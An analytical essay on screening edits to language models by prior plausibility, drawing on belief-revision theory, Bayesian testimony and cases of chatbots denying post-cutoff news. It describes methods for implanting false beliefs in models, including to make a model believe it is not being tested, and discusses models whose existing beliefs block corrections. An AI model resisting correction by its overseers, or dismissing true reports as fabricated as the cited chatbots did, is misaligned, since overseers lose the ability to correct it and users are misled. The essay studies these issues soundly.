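# What plausibility screens on language model edits cost: rejected truths, entrenched errors and the falsehoods that still pass

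## What a plausibility screen on edits is, and the errors it can make

A large language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when its developer trains it on a very large body of text. The text stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and contains mistakes, so a deployed model is out of date on some matters and wrong about others. Training a new model for each correction would cost far too much, so developers make smaller changes instead. Here, an edit is a deliberate change to what a trained model treats as true, made in its weights or through its prompt. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list the usual purposes as keeping a model current, removing sensitive information and fixing individual errors. Safety researchers also use edits. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe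 evaluations in which the researcher wants the model to hold a false belief, for instance that nobody is testing it.

A plausibility screen is a proposed way to help decide which edits to a language model to accept. It measures the probability the model gives a claim before the edit, and rejects the edit if that probability is below a threshold. This is appealing because a model trained on much of the written record will give most absurd claims a low probability. But the model can also give a low probability to real news and discoveries, so the screen may reject them, and well-made falsehoods often seem probable enough to pass.

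We use words like "believe" in the modest sense that Sutradhar and Roger adopt, where a model believes a claim if it behaves as if it does.

### Three ways to make an edit

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the three main methods on a set of false facts. One of these facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, while ordinary recipes give 350°F.

Prompting puts the claim into the text the model reads before the user's question. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and kept the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit lasts only while the prompt is in place.

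Mechanistic editing changes the weights in the parts of the network that carry one association. The editor supplies a subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking is"), the old object (350F) and the new one (450F), and an algorithm computes the weight change. A longer story has to be broken into a series of these one-sentence replacements.

In synthetic document finetuning, a second model writes thousands of documents (news articles, textbook passages, academic papers) that presuppose the new temperature, and the editor trains the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents, put a marker at the start of each, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the markers and web pages, the edited model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

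Editing methods differ in how well the new claim carries over to related tasks and holds up under challenge. Slocum and colleagues asked edited models to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and then argued with them. Across 24 false facts, prompted models used the new claim in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Mechanistic edits mostly failed to carry over to related tasks. Document finetuning did well on both measures, except with claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

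The difference between prompting a model and changing its weights has since become less sharp. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary small model goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cites the prompt as its source. They then trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in a tag before the text. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that used the tagged fact without citing the tag rose from 0.09 to 0.86. For a model trained this way, a line in the prompt does much of what used to require a separate finetuning run, and a screen that checks only the training pipeline would miss it.

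A screen can stand in front of any of these methods, because it needs only the claim and the unedited model.

### From the success postulate to a credible set

Philosophers and logicians worked on a cleaner version of the problem long before language models existed. The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it, and writes K ∗ a for the agent's beliefs after learning the sentence a. One of its axioms is the success postulate:

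a ∈ K ∗ a

The agent believes the new sentence afterwards, whatever it says. Ordinary model editing has the same aim, since an edit counts as a failure if the model does not give the new answer.

Real agents often turn new information away, and Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, dropped the success postulate for that reason. They add a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation:

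K ∘ a = K ∗ a, if a is in C

K ∘ a = K, otherwise

Booth, Fermé and colleagues name "insufficient plausibility" as one ground for refusing an input in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*. The rule either accepts the input or changes nothing. The variant in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a third outcome for sentences of intermediate credibility: the agent does not adopt the sentence but stops believing its negation. In model editing, ∗ corresponds to the editing method and C to the screen, so a poor method can still spoil an edit that the screen was right to accept.

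Hansson and colleagues define C without any probabilities. To get such a set from a language model one needs a number for each claim, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, supply a way to compute it. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability of every answer that assents (yes, sure, indeed); call the sum as(p). Do the same for the answers that dissent, and call that ds(p). The model's credence in p, meaning the strength of its belief, is then

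cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent excludes evasive answers, which would otherwise make every belief look weaker than it is. If a model assigns 0.02 to assent, 0.58 to dissent and the remaining 0.40 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.02/0.60, or about 3%. A screen with threshold t accepts an edit only if its proposition is in the credible set C = {p : cr(p) ≥ t}, so at t = 5% it rejects this one.

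If the model's credences obeyed the laws of probability, the set of sentences that pass the screen would meet several of the conditions that Hansson and colleagues consider. Logically equivalent sentences would pass or fail together, and contradictions would always fail. Anything that follows from a credible sentence would also be credible, since a claim is never more probable than its consequences. Two credible sentences could still have an incredible conjunction, and Hansson and colleagues agree that this should be possible. Ten edits could therefore each pass the screen alone even though the model assigns a very low probability to all ten being true together.

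A screen with a fixed probability threshold can accept "a or b" while rejecting both a and b, which violates the plausible condition that if "a or b" is credible, at least one of them is. Suppose thirty candidates stand in an election held after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model gives each about a 3% chance of winning. At a threshold of 5%, the screen accepts that one of the thirty won but rejects every report of who it was, including the true one. The same problem arises for any question with many possible answers, so a fixed threshold on raw probability works against specific claims. Comparing each claim with its most likely rivals removes much of this bias, because the candidates in this example are all about equally likely.

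Hansson and colleagues also adapt an older design, Makinson's "screened revision", which needs no probabilities. It fixes a set of core beliefs and accepts every sentence consistent with them. An election upset would pass, however unlikely, because it contradicts nothing in the core. The drawbacks are the work of drawing up the core and any mistakes that go into it.

Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, object to the condition on consequences. Someone might reject "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today" but accept it together with the news that the King visited a local school. A threshold on coherent probabilities can't reproduce this in a single step, because the two claims together are never more probable than the lunch alone. But if the editor adds the school visit first and then measures the lunch's probability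 again, the lunch may pass. A threshold screen's verdict can therefore depend on the order in which edits arrive.

### Where the analogy is loose

The formal theory describes an agent whose beliefs are all-or-nothing and, in most versions, consistent. Language models fit neither description well. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, proves that if even one of an agent's possible states has inconsistent beliefs, no operation satisfies all the postulates that Booth and colleagues set for credibility-limited revision. So the theorems do not apply directly to language models, and the theory is useful here mainly for showing which assumptions a screen would need.

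Edits also spread poorly to related claims. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on a simplified corpus and compared its probabilities after an edit with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same data. The two consistently diverged because the edit did not carry over properly. A screen on such a model would test the next edit partly against probabilities that the last one should have changed.

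Even a single estimate is harder to read than the formula suggests. Hase and colleagues note that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by giving the words "I am 80% sure" a probability near 1. Nobody knows which a given model relies on, and a threshold on token probabilities measures only the first. A model may also have no single set of beliefs to measure. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and that its "beliefs" belong to whichever writer the context calls up. If so, a claim could pass the screen under one prompt and fail under another. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, while one whose later training rewards truthful answers may have them. That makes a chat model a better candidate for a screen than the pretrained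 model it was built from, though training on human feedback can also make token probabilities less reliable.

A deliberate screen is also different from built-in resistance, a model's tendency to take up implausible claims less fully even without a rule requiring it. An operator can log, appeal and reverse a screen's decision, and a refused edit leaves the model unchanged. Resistance remains after an operator switches the screen off, and it can leave an edit partly done. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on documents containing the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when they asked it to critique a text.

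### Whether a model should refuse edits at all

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible when people can change its behaviour even if the system has an incentive not to change. A fully corrigible language model would accept any edit, and Hase and colleagues see good reason to want that. They argue that a model should adopt a new belief that everyone trusts, however sharply it conflicts with the model's earlier beliefs. Editing tools also need testing on the hardest cases, which are the model's core beliefs.

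The same authors point out that nobody can say what a successful edit of the most extreme kind would look like. If a model were edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo crews brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The authors also argue that some edits, such as 2+2=5, conflict so strongly with everything else the model holds that one might "reasonably decide no belief revision process should be required" for them.

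Hase and colleagues' more practical worry is that edit requests lack context. A typical request in the research datasets pairs the input "The Space Needle is in" with the output "London", and gives no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this would want to know who said so. Some users also try to convince public chatbots of false things, and a degree of doubt helps a model stay truthful there. Hase and colleagues conclude that the editing problem has no definite answer until someone specifies whether the model should defer to every request or resist false ones from people it has no reason to trust.

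A plausibility screen fills this gap with the only evidence that is always available, the model's prior. This is a reasonable fallback for an anonymous edit but a poor policy for one that comes with a source. A report from a news agency and the same sentence from an unknown user deserve different treatment, and a screen that looks only at the claim cannot distinguish them. A screen also doesn't help much against the other attack that Hase and colleagues mention, finetuning that removes a model's safety training, because the finetuning data need not contain any claim that a screen could score.

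The conflict with corrigibility also depends on who can overrule the screen. If the developer can override a refusal, people keep full control, and a refusal only prompts them to check the edit again. Otherwise, the model's existing beliefs can block the edits meant to correct them.

### The four cases and the two error rates

Every edit falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its claim is true and whether the claim is plausible, meaning that its prior plausibility under the model reaches the threshold.

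| | Plausible to the model: the screen admits it | Implausible to the model: the screen refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Correct acceptance. "Beyoncé released a new album in 2024." | False rejection of a surprising truth. "The Assad regime in Syria has fallen." |
| **False** | False acceptance of a plausible falsehood. "Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air." | Correct rejection. "Gravity follows an inverse cube law." |

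The Syrian case and both falsehoods come from Slocum and colleagues, who sorted their false claims by roughly judging how hard each would be to implant, so the claims' places in the table are illustrative. They report that the newsworthy true events they picked from after the training cutoff tended to be surprising, so the false versions, in which nothing happened, looked more plausible beforehand. A claim's column also depends on the model. A model whose training data stop in 2023 may assign a low probability to Assad's fall in December 2024, while a model with later data will already have learned of it.

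The false rejection rate is the share of true edits that the screen refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false edits that it admits. Raising the threshold can only shrink the credible set, so the false rejection rate rises or stays level while the false acceptance rate falls or stays level. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many of the incoming edits are false.

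When most incoming edits are true, a screen can accept most of them and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose 1,000 edits arrive, 900 of them true, and the screen has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 40%. It refuses 90 true edits and 60 false ones, so 60% of its refusals are mistakes.

False rejections do more lasting harm when they block the correction of an error the model has already learned. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, it will rate the correction to 350°F as implausible, and the screen will reject it. This is entrenchment, in which a belief persists because the model uses it to judge the evidence against it. The usual editing benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because almost all of them, as Hase and colleagues note, measure how well a method turns true answers into false ones. A screen that refused every edit would score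 perfectly on a benchmark made up only of false edits, and its false rejection rate could not be computed without true edits to test.

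## Setting the threshold: when rejecting an implausible claim is rational

A model's prior for a claim is only one of the things that bear on whether to accept an edit. The other is the evidence that comes with the edit, usually a report from some source. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

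posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain it with the example of a new pregnancy test. The makers try the test on many women, wait to see who was pregnant, and count the positive results in each group. If 95% of the pregnant women and 1% of the others test positive, the ratio is 95, and a positive result multiplies the odds of pregnancy by 95. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't change the odds.

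A threshold on the prior ignores the likelihood ratio of the source's report. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.001, and the source's report has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are about 10 to 1 and the probability is about 0.91. A screen with a threshold of 0.01 rejects this edit. The same screen passes a falsehood with a prior of 0.3 from a worthless source, whose report has a ratio of 1, although that claim is still 70% likely to be false given everything the operator knows. No single threshold gets both cases right, because any threshold low enough to admit the well-sourced claim also admits the falsehood.

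Whether 0.91 is high enough depends on the harm each error does. Let k be the harm from admitting a falsehood divided by the harm from losing a truth. If the posterior probability is p, accepting the edit carries an expected harm of (1 − p)k, and refusing it carries an expected harm of p. Accepting is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds k, so the full rule is:

accept if prior odds × likelihood ratio > k

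Solving this for the prior gives a threshold that depends on the source's ratio. With k = 1, the threshold is about 0.0001 for a source with a ratio of 10,000 and 0.5 for a worthless source, which has a ratio of 1. A screen that applies a threshold of 0.01 to every claim is therefore correct only for sources with a ratio of 99.

### What a screen does to a stream of edits

An operator who receives edits without usable source information can still consider the screen's average effect. The table shows two hypothetical streams of 1,000 edits that differ only in how many of the edits are true. In both, the screen rejects a quarter of the true edits and admits 60% of the false ones.

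| | Mostly true stream | Mostly false stream |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible truths, admitted | 600 | 150 |
| Surprising truths, refused | 200 | 50 |
| Plausible falsehoods, admitted | 120 | 480 |
| Implausible falsehoods, refused | 80 | 320 |
| False share of accepted edits, no screen | 20% | 80% |
| False share of accepted edits, with screen | 16.7% | 76.2% |
| Break-even value of k | 2.5 | 0.16 |

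In the mostly true stream, the screen blocks 80 falsehoods and loses 200 truths. The false share of accepted edits falls only from 20% to 16.7% (120 out of 720). If one lost truth counts as one unit of harm, blocking the falsehoods saves 80k units and losing the truths costs 200. The screen therefore pays only if admitting a falsehood is more than 2.5 times as harmful as losing a truth. The break-even ratio is simply the number of truths lost per falsehood blocked, and it follows from the error rates and the make-up of the stream:

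break-even k = (true edits / false edits) × false rejection rate / (1 − false acceptance rate)

In the mostly false stream, the same screen blocks 320 falsehoods and loses 50 truths, so the break-even ratio falls to about 0.16. The screen is worth using even if losing a truth is six times as harmful as admitting a falsehood. But about three quarters of the edits it accepts are still false.

The operator could also refuse everything, which in the mostly false stream would lose 200 truths and admit no falsehoods. If both errors are equally harmful, this is better than using the screen, which makes 530 errors (480 falsehoods admitted and 50 truths lost). The screen beats both accepting everything and refusing everything only when k, the harm of admitting a falsehood divided by the harm of losing a truth, is between about 0.16 and 0.31. In the mostly true stream, the range is 2.5 to 5. These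 ranges are narrow because the screen's verdict is weak evidence in this example. Passing multiplies the odds that an edit is true by 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, and failing multiplies them by 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63.

The same reasoning shows where to put the threshold. An operator can check a sample of incoming edits for truth, sort them by prior plausibility, and set the threshold at the level below which the odds of truth drop under k. With k = 2.5, for example, the screen should refuse edits only in the range where fewer than 71% are true. If the share of true edits doesn't fall as plausibility falls, no threshold will help. The operator needs the checked sample because the model's own probabilities can be misleading even when the model is well calibrated.

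### Why useful edits tend to surprise the model

A good model assigns high probability to most true claims, but editors look for the ones it gets wrong. A model makes a mistake when it assigns more probability to a wrong answer than to the right one. The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the correction must start below 0.5 and will often start far below it. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject every correction of this kind.

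This is a selection effect, because the edits that reach the screen are not a random sample of claims. It can occur even when the model is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of all the claims it rates at 3% are true. Take 10,000 such claims, of which 300 are true and 9,700 false. If editors with good sources submit 200 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, 80% of the submitted claims are true, even though the model's 3% estimate was correct for the full 10,000. In terms of the rule above, the submission is itself evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 129.

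The ratio would be much lower on an open form that anyone can use. If the model is well informed, a false edit usually contradicts a correct answer, so careless and malicious edits tend to have low priors too, unless the people submitting them choose claims that sound plausible, which a later section covers. A low prior should therefore be treated differently depending on the channel. In a feed of corrections from specialists, it mostly shows that the edit would change the model's answer, while on the open form it is better evidence that the edit is false.

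Some evidence suggests that real errors behave differently from the artificial ones in benchmarks. Hase and colleagues cite an earlier finding that putting a falsehood into a model is easier than correcting a mistake it already holds. They add that as models learn more, their remaining errors lie in harder material, such as graduate-level science, where reliable labels are difficult to collect. Neither point measures how implausible the corrections are, but both suggest that an operator who tests a screen on easy, well-known facts will underestimate how often it rejects true corrections among the edits that matter most.

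### Hume's argument and the lottery reply

David Hume argued in "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that the improbability of a report's content can be a reason to reject it. He starts from the principle that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. We trust testimony, he says, only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. If someone reports an event that goes against uniform experience, we weigh our experience of witnesses against our experience of nature. The testimony loses force as the event becomes more unusual, and for a miracle it may have none left. Hume quotes the Roman saying "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", which refers to a statesman famous for his honesty.

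Richard Price, who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published, replied to Hume in his *Four Dissertations* of 1767. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the last dissertation as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. Price held that an event's improbability does not in itself weaken testimony for it. He argued that a report can be false only if the witness means to deceive or has been deceived, and that neither need be more likely when the event is rare. His example was a lottery, which Earman works through in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) using a later analysis by Pierre-Simon Laplace.

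Suppose a lottery has N tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If it did win, the chance of this announcement is 0.9. If another ticket won, the chance is only 0.1/(N − 1), because a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the N − 1 wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9(N − 1). The prior odds are 1/(N − 1), so the posterior odds are 9 and the probability that ticket 79 won is 0.9, however many tickets there are. This is why people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a national lottery, even though that number had only a one-in-millions chance of winning.

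Earman shows that the result doesn't hold for every honest witness, contrary to what Price thought. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten reports that a white ball was drawn. The only way to be wrong about a black ball is to call it white, so the chance of a false "white" is the full 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability that the ball is white is 1 in 112. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the prior and the error rate would be the same, but the ratio would be 8,991 because the witness's errors would be spread evenly over 999 wrong tickets. If the witness had bet on ticket 79 and named it in every false report, the ratio for a report of ticket 79 would be 9 again.

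Earman accepts a limited version of Hume's conclusion. For any witness who might be mistaken or lying, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. A fixed threshold on the prior would be justified only if some story were too improbable to believe on anyone's word, which does not follow.

Hume's maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Earman considers this trivial because he takes it to mean only that the testimony must make the event more likely than not. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican (2013) thinks Hume deserves more credit and reads the maxim as a comparison of two separate numbers: f, how often this kind of testimony is false, and m, the prior probability of the event. If f doesn't depend on what the witness reports, a true report has probability m(1 − f) and a false one (1 − m)f, so the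 true report is more probable exactly when f is less than m.

This criterion gives the right answer in medicine. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is wrong one time in a thousand. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition, and most people would guess far higher.

But the test fails for detailed reports, as Millican shows with a radio announcement from 8 April 1967. Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped the leading horses. Even if one such announcement in twenty were wrong, that rate would be far higher than the prior probability of this exact outcome. Listeners were still right to believe the announcement, because a mistaken announcer would be very unlikely to report that horse and that accident. Millican therefore revises the maxim to compare the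 event's prior probability with the chance of hearing this particular report if the event had not happened.

The revised maxim matters for edits because a source's general error rate can badly understate the support it gives to a specific claim. In the election example, the model gives each of thirty candidates about a 3% chance of winning. Suppose a news agency names the wrong winner 1% of the time and is equally likely to name any of the losers. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of about 2,900 and raises the named candidate's probability from 3% to 99%. A yes-or-no claim such as "the drug works" is more like the urn. If the same agency gets 1% of these wrong in each direction, the likelihood ratio is only 99, and its report raises the probability of a claim with a 0.1% prior to about 9%.

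A low prior should count for less against a name, date or figure from a careful source than against a yes-or-no claim from the same source. This holds only if the source's errors are accidental. Someone who wants a particular falsehood in the model will submit exactly that falsehood, so its detail adds no support.

### Judging sources by what they say

The likelihood-ratio rule is only as accurate as the estimate of the source's reliability. Hahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate it. An outcome-based estimate compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as the makers of the pregnancy test did. An expectation-based estimate is based on how plausible the source's report is. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you become very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger.

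People seem to reason in this second way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected. The evidence that unexpected claims lower a source's rating was weaker, since one experiment found this effect but another was inconclusive.

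A plausibility screen's refusals record only that the model rated the claims implausible. Because they look like a record of each contributor's quality, an operator might be tempted into expectation-based judgement, such as trusting a contributor less after twenty refusals. If the operator then combines that lower trust with the model's prior to judge the contributor's next claim, the decision counts the model's prior twice.

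The philosopher Erik Olsson's formal version of the strategy can be used to calculate the danger. The agent starts with a spread of possible reliabilities for the source, from always wrong to always right. After each report, it gives more weight to the reliabilities that fit its current beliefs. In many of the simulations below, the average starting reliability is about 0.67, so a first report doubles the odds of a claim. If the source asserts a claim that the agent gives a probability of 0.1, the agent's belief rises to 0.18 and its trust in the source falls to 0.55. If the source then asserts another, unrelated claim with a prior of 0.1, trust falls to 0.45, even if both claims are true. Below 0.5, the agent treats the source as more often wrong than right, so it takes the source's next assertion as evidence that the asserted claim is false.

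*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) tested the strategy in simulated worlds where the truth was known. An agent received ten reports about one hypothesis from one source. The simulations varied the source's true reliability and the hypothesis's base rate (how often it was true) from 0 to 1, with 1,000 runs of each combination. The paper compared agents that adjusted their trust in the source with one that kept it fixed at about 0.66. When the agents began with no information about the hypothesis, adjusting trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

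Giving the agents the true base rate as their prior had mixed results. When base rates were close to 0 or 1, Olsson's agent estimated the source's reliability much more accurately. It also formed more accurate beliefs than the fixed-trust agent when the source was wrong more often than right. But when the source was highly reliable and the base rate extreme, it did worse than the fixed-trust agent, and worse than it had done without the base rate. Merdes and colleagues found that the trust-adjusting agents "virtually ignore the data" at extreme base rates. This is the most worrying result for model editing, because surprising news from a good agency combines a reliable source with a prior close to zero.

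*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), which documents an earlier version of the simulation, reports that judging sources by content fails in unfavourable settings but can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. For a language model, this means the strategy is safest on subjects the model already knows well. It is less safe where the model needs correction, because its background knowledge there is in doubt.

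Communication between agents can make the errors worse. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated networks of 50 agents for 50 steps, with a hypothesis that was always true. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that adjusted their trust and talked to one another moved towards the truth fastest. Agents that talked but kept their trust fixed later overtook them on average, because some groups of trust-adjusting agents settled on the wrong answer. Those groups then treated evidence against their answer as coming from a source that was usually wrong, which strengthened their error. The authors disagreed with one another about how much the early speed was worth.

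In the later simulations of Hahn and colleagues, accuracy again differed little between the strategies, but polarisation differed widely. They counted a population as polarised if it contained at least one agent almost certain of the claim and one almost certain of its opposite. Agents with fixed trust who did not communicate never reached that state. Adjusting trust produced polarisation even without communication, and combining the two could produce more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects. These are simple agents with one hypothesis, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but the mechanism could if an operator scored sources by each model's own judgements. Two models with different initial errors could then come to rely on different sources and draw opposite conclusions from the same feed.

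An operator who knows little about a source can instead start from a modest fixed estimate of its reliability. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow identified conditions under which agents reach accurate beliefs even though they misjudge the quality of their evidence. Mainly, the agent must be right about which way each report points, and the reports must be independent, so that many reports can make up for a poor estimate. A single edit doesn't allow mistakes to average out, so the size of the likelihood ratio matters more there than in the paper's simulations. The better way to estimate that ratio is to check a random sample of each source's past claims against independent evidence. The sample must include claims that the screen refused, or the result will again depend on the probabilities the model already assigned.

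## Testing the screen on events after the training cutoff

Recent news is a convenient source of true edits that a model may rate as implausible, because a tester can look up what happened and the model can't have learned it in pretraining. In the basic test, the tester runs true reports of recent events and false reports of similar form through the screen, then counts how many of each the screen rejects. Choosing the reports takes most of the work, because a badly chosen set can make a poor screen look good.

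### When the world has changed

In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished belief revision, in which an agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same, from belief update, in which the agent's beliefs change because the world has. AGM is a theory of revision, but most news is about changes in the world and so requires update.

The difference affects what else the agent should conclude. Suppose you know that a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. If someone looks and tells you the book is there, you can infer that the magazine isn't. If someone instead puts the book on the floor, you can't infer this, because the magazine may have been there already. Formally, revision selects the possible worlds that fit the new information and lie closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. Update takes each world the agent thought possible,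 changes it as little as the new information requires, and keeps all the results.

Old evidence also counts for less when the world may have changed. Suppose a model's training data contain thousands of documents that name one person as a country's finance minister in early 2025. They are strong evidence against a report that someone else held the post then, but much weaker evidence about who holds it 18 months later. If ministers stay for four years on average, and the chance of a change is the same in every month, then

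P(change within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/4)

For t = 1.5, the probability of a change is about 31%, however sure the model was at its cutoff. A model that was 99.9% sure of the minister's name should now be only about 69% sure that the same person is in office. If it still gives 99.9%, its odds on a change are about 450 times too low. A report of a change with a likelihood ratio of 100 should raise the probability of a change to about 98%, but with the stale prior it raises it to only 9%.

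The 31% is split among all the possible successors. As with the thirty election candidates, a screen with a fixed threshold could therefore accept that the minister has left but reject every report of who took over. The prior is lower still if the minister left in an unusual way. The constant rate is also a simplification, because fixed terms concentrate changes around known dates.

Telling the model today's date may not be enough to correct the prior. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states when asked for the current year with the year implied by the tense it uses to continue openings such as "In 2027 there". Putting a target year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but the implied year in only 1.7%. The experiment didn't measure belief in particular events, so a tester should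 run the screen with and without a date in the prompt. In both conditions, the probability the model assigns to changes of office should rise with the time since the cutoff.

### Denials by chat assistants

Some well-known failures of chat assistants look like the effect of a stale prior. The evidence for them is anecdotes about conversations, which people share because the answers were strikingly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a screen would reject true news.

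US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, a journalist at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and that this version's knowledge cutoff was September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that any reports of it came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

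At least some users soon got correct answers. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, got one from ChatGPT a couple of hours later and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which produced the CJR article, repeated the question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The centre concluded that the fault lay in how the product decides when to search, because OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked four chatbots the same questions and got accurate answers from most of them.

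Yet months later ChatGPT was still telling one user that Maduro was in power. The transcript is in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite. The blogger listed reports by CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and others. ChatGPT answered that such a major claim would need overwhelming evidence, and that the listed pages might be fabricated or misread. It added that the world's press would have covered such an event extensively, and that no such coverage existed.

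The demand for strong evidence follows Hume's argument and is reasonable for an anonymous rumour. The argument that a real event would have left a trail fails for a model that relies on its training data. Those data would contain no trace of an event in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of a trace has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The same post reprints another writer's complaint that in late April ChatGPT named Eric Adams as mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. That change of office was scheduled, so the problem also affects ordinary events.

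A similar case occurred with Google's Gemini 3 before its release on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model a day early. He could not convince it that the year was 2025. His own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. When he showed the model news articles and images, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed to small details as proof. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, so the episode may not represent the released product.

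Some users of the released model later reported that its visible reasoning still treated current news as satire or a hypothetical scenario, even when the news came from its own searches. Its final answers were usually reasonable, so a tester who reads only the answers could miss a doubt that affects the probabilities a screen uses.

A screen that scores claims with the unedited model alone, much like Gemini with its search tool off, cannot look up events after the training cutoff. Search may fix this, but testers should test the screen both with and without it and report the results separately. Otherwise, a good result with search could hide a high false rejection rate when the search fails or never starts.

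### Choosing the events

To select events, a tester can borrow from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that estimates when a model's training data end. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by topic within each day. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average. A language model turned the articles into about 8,400 candidate questions. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, or about one in five.

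Their main criterion was that nobody could have answered the question accurately before the event was in the news. They accepted questions about the date of an actor's death and about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They rejected questions about the date of Rosh Hashanah, which the calendar fixes, and about the winner of the previous year's Grand National, which had already been reported. A test set full of questions like the rejected ones would make a screen look far better at judging news than it is.

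The tester must also find out when the model's knowledge ends, because the developer's stated date is unreliable. OpenAI gives July 2024 for its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped in September 2023. The model's own answer was September 2021. A model's knowledge can also decline in stages. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024.

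Tests can even give different cutoffs for the same model. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose developer gives a cutoff of December 2023, Pęzik and colleagues found drops in February and September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for people who test financial strategies on past data, found that the model's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, although its responses still indicated knowledge for another seven quarters. The two benchmarks use different questions, and a model may answer questions about a year's headlines much more accurately than questions about its finer detail.

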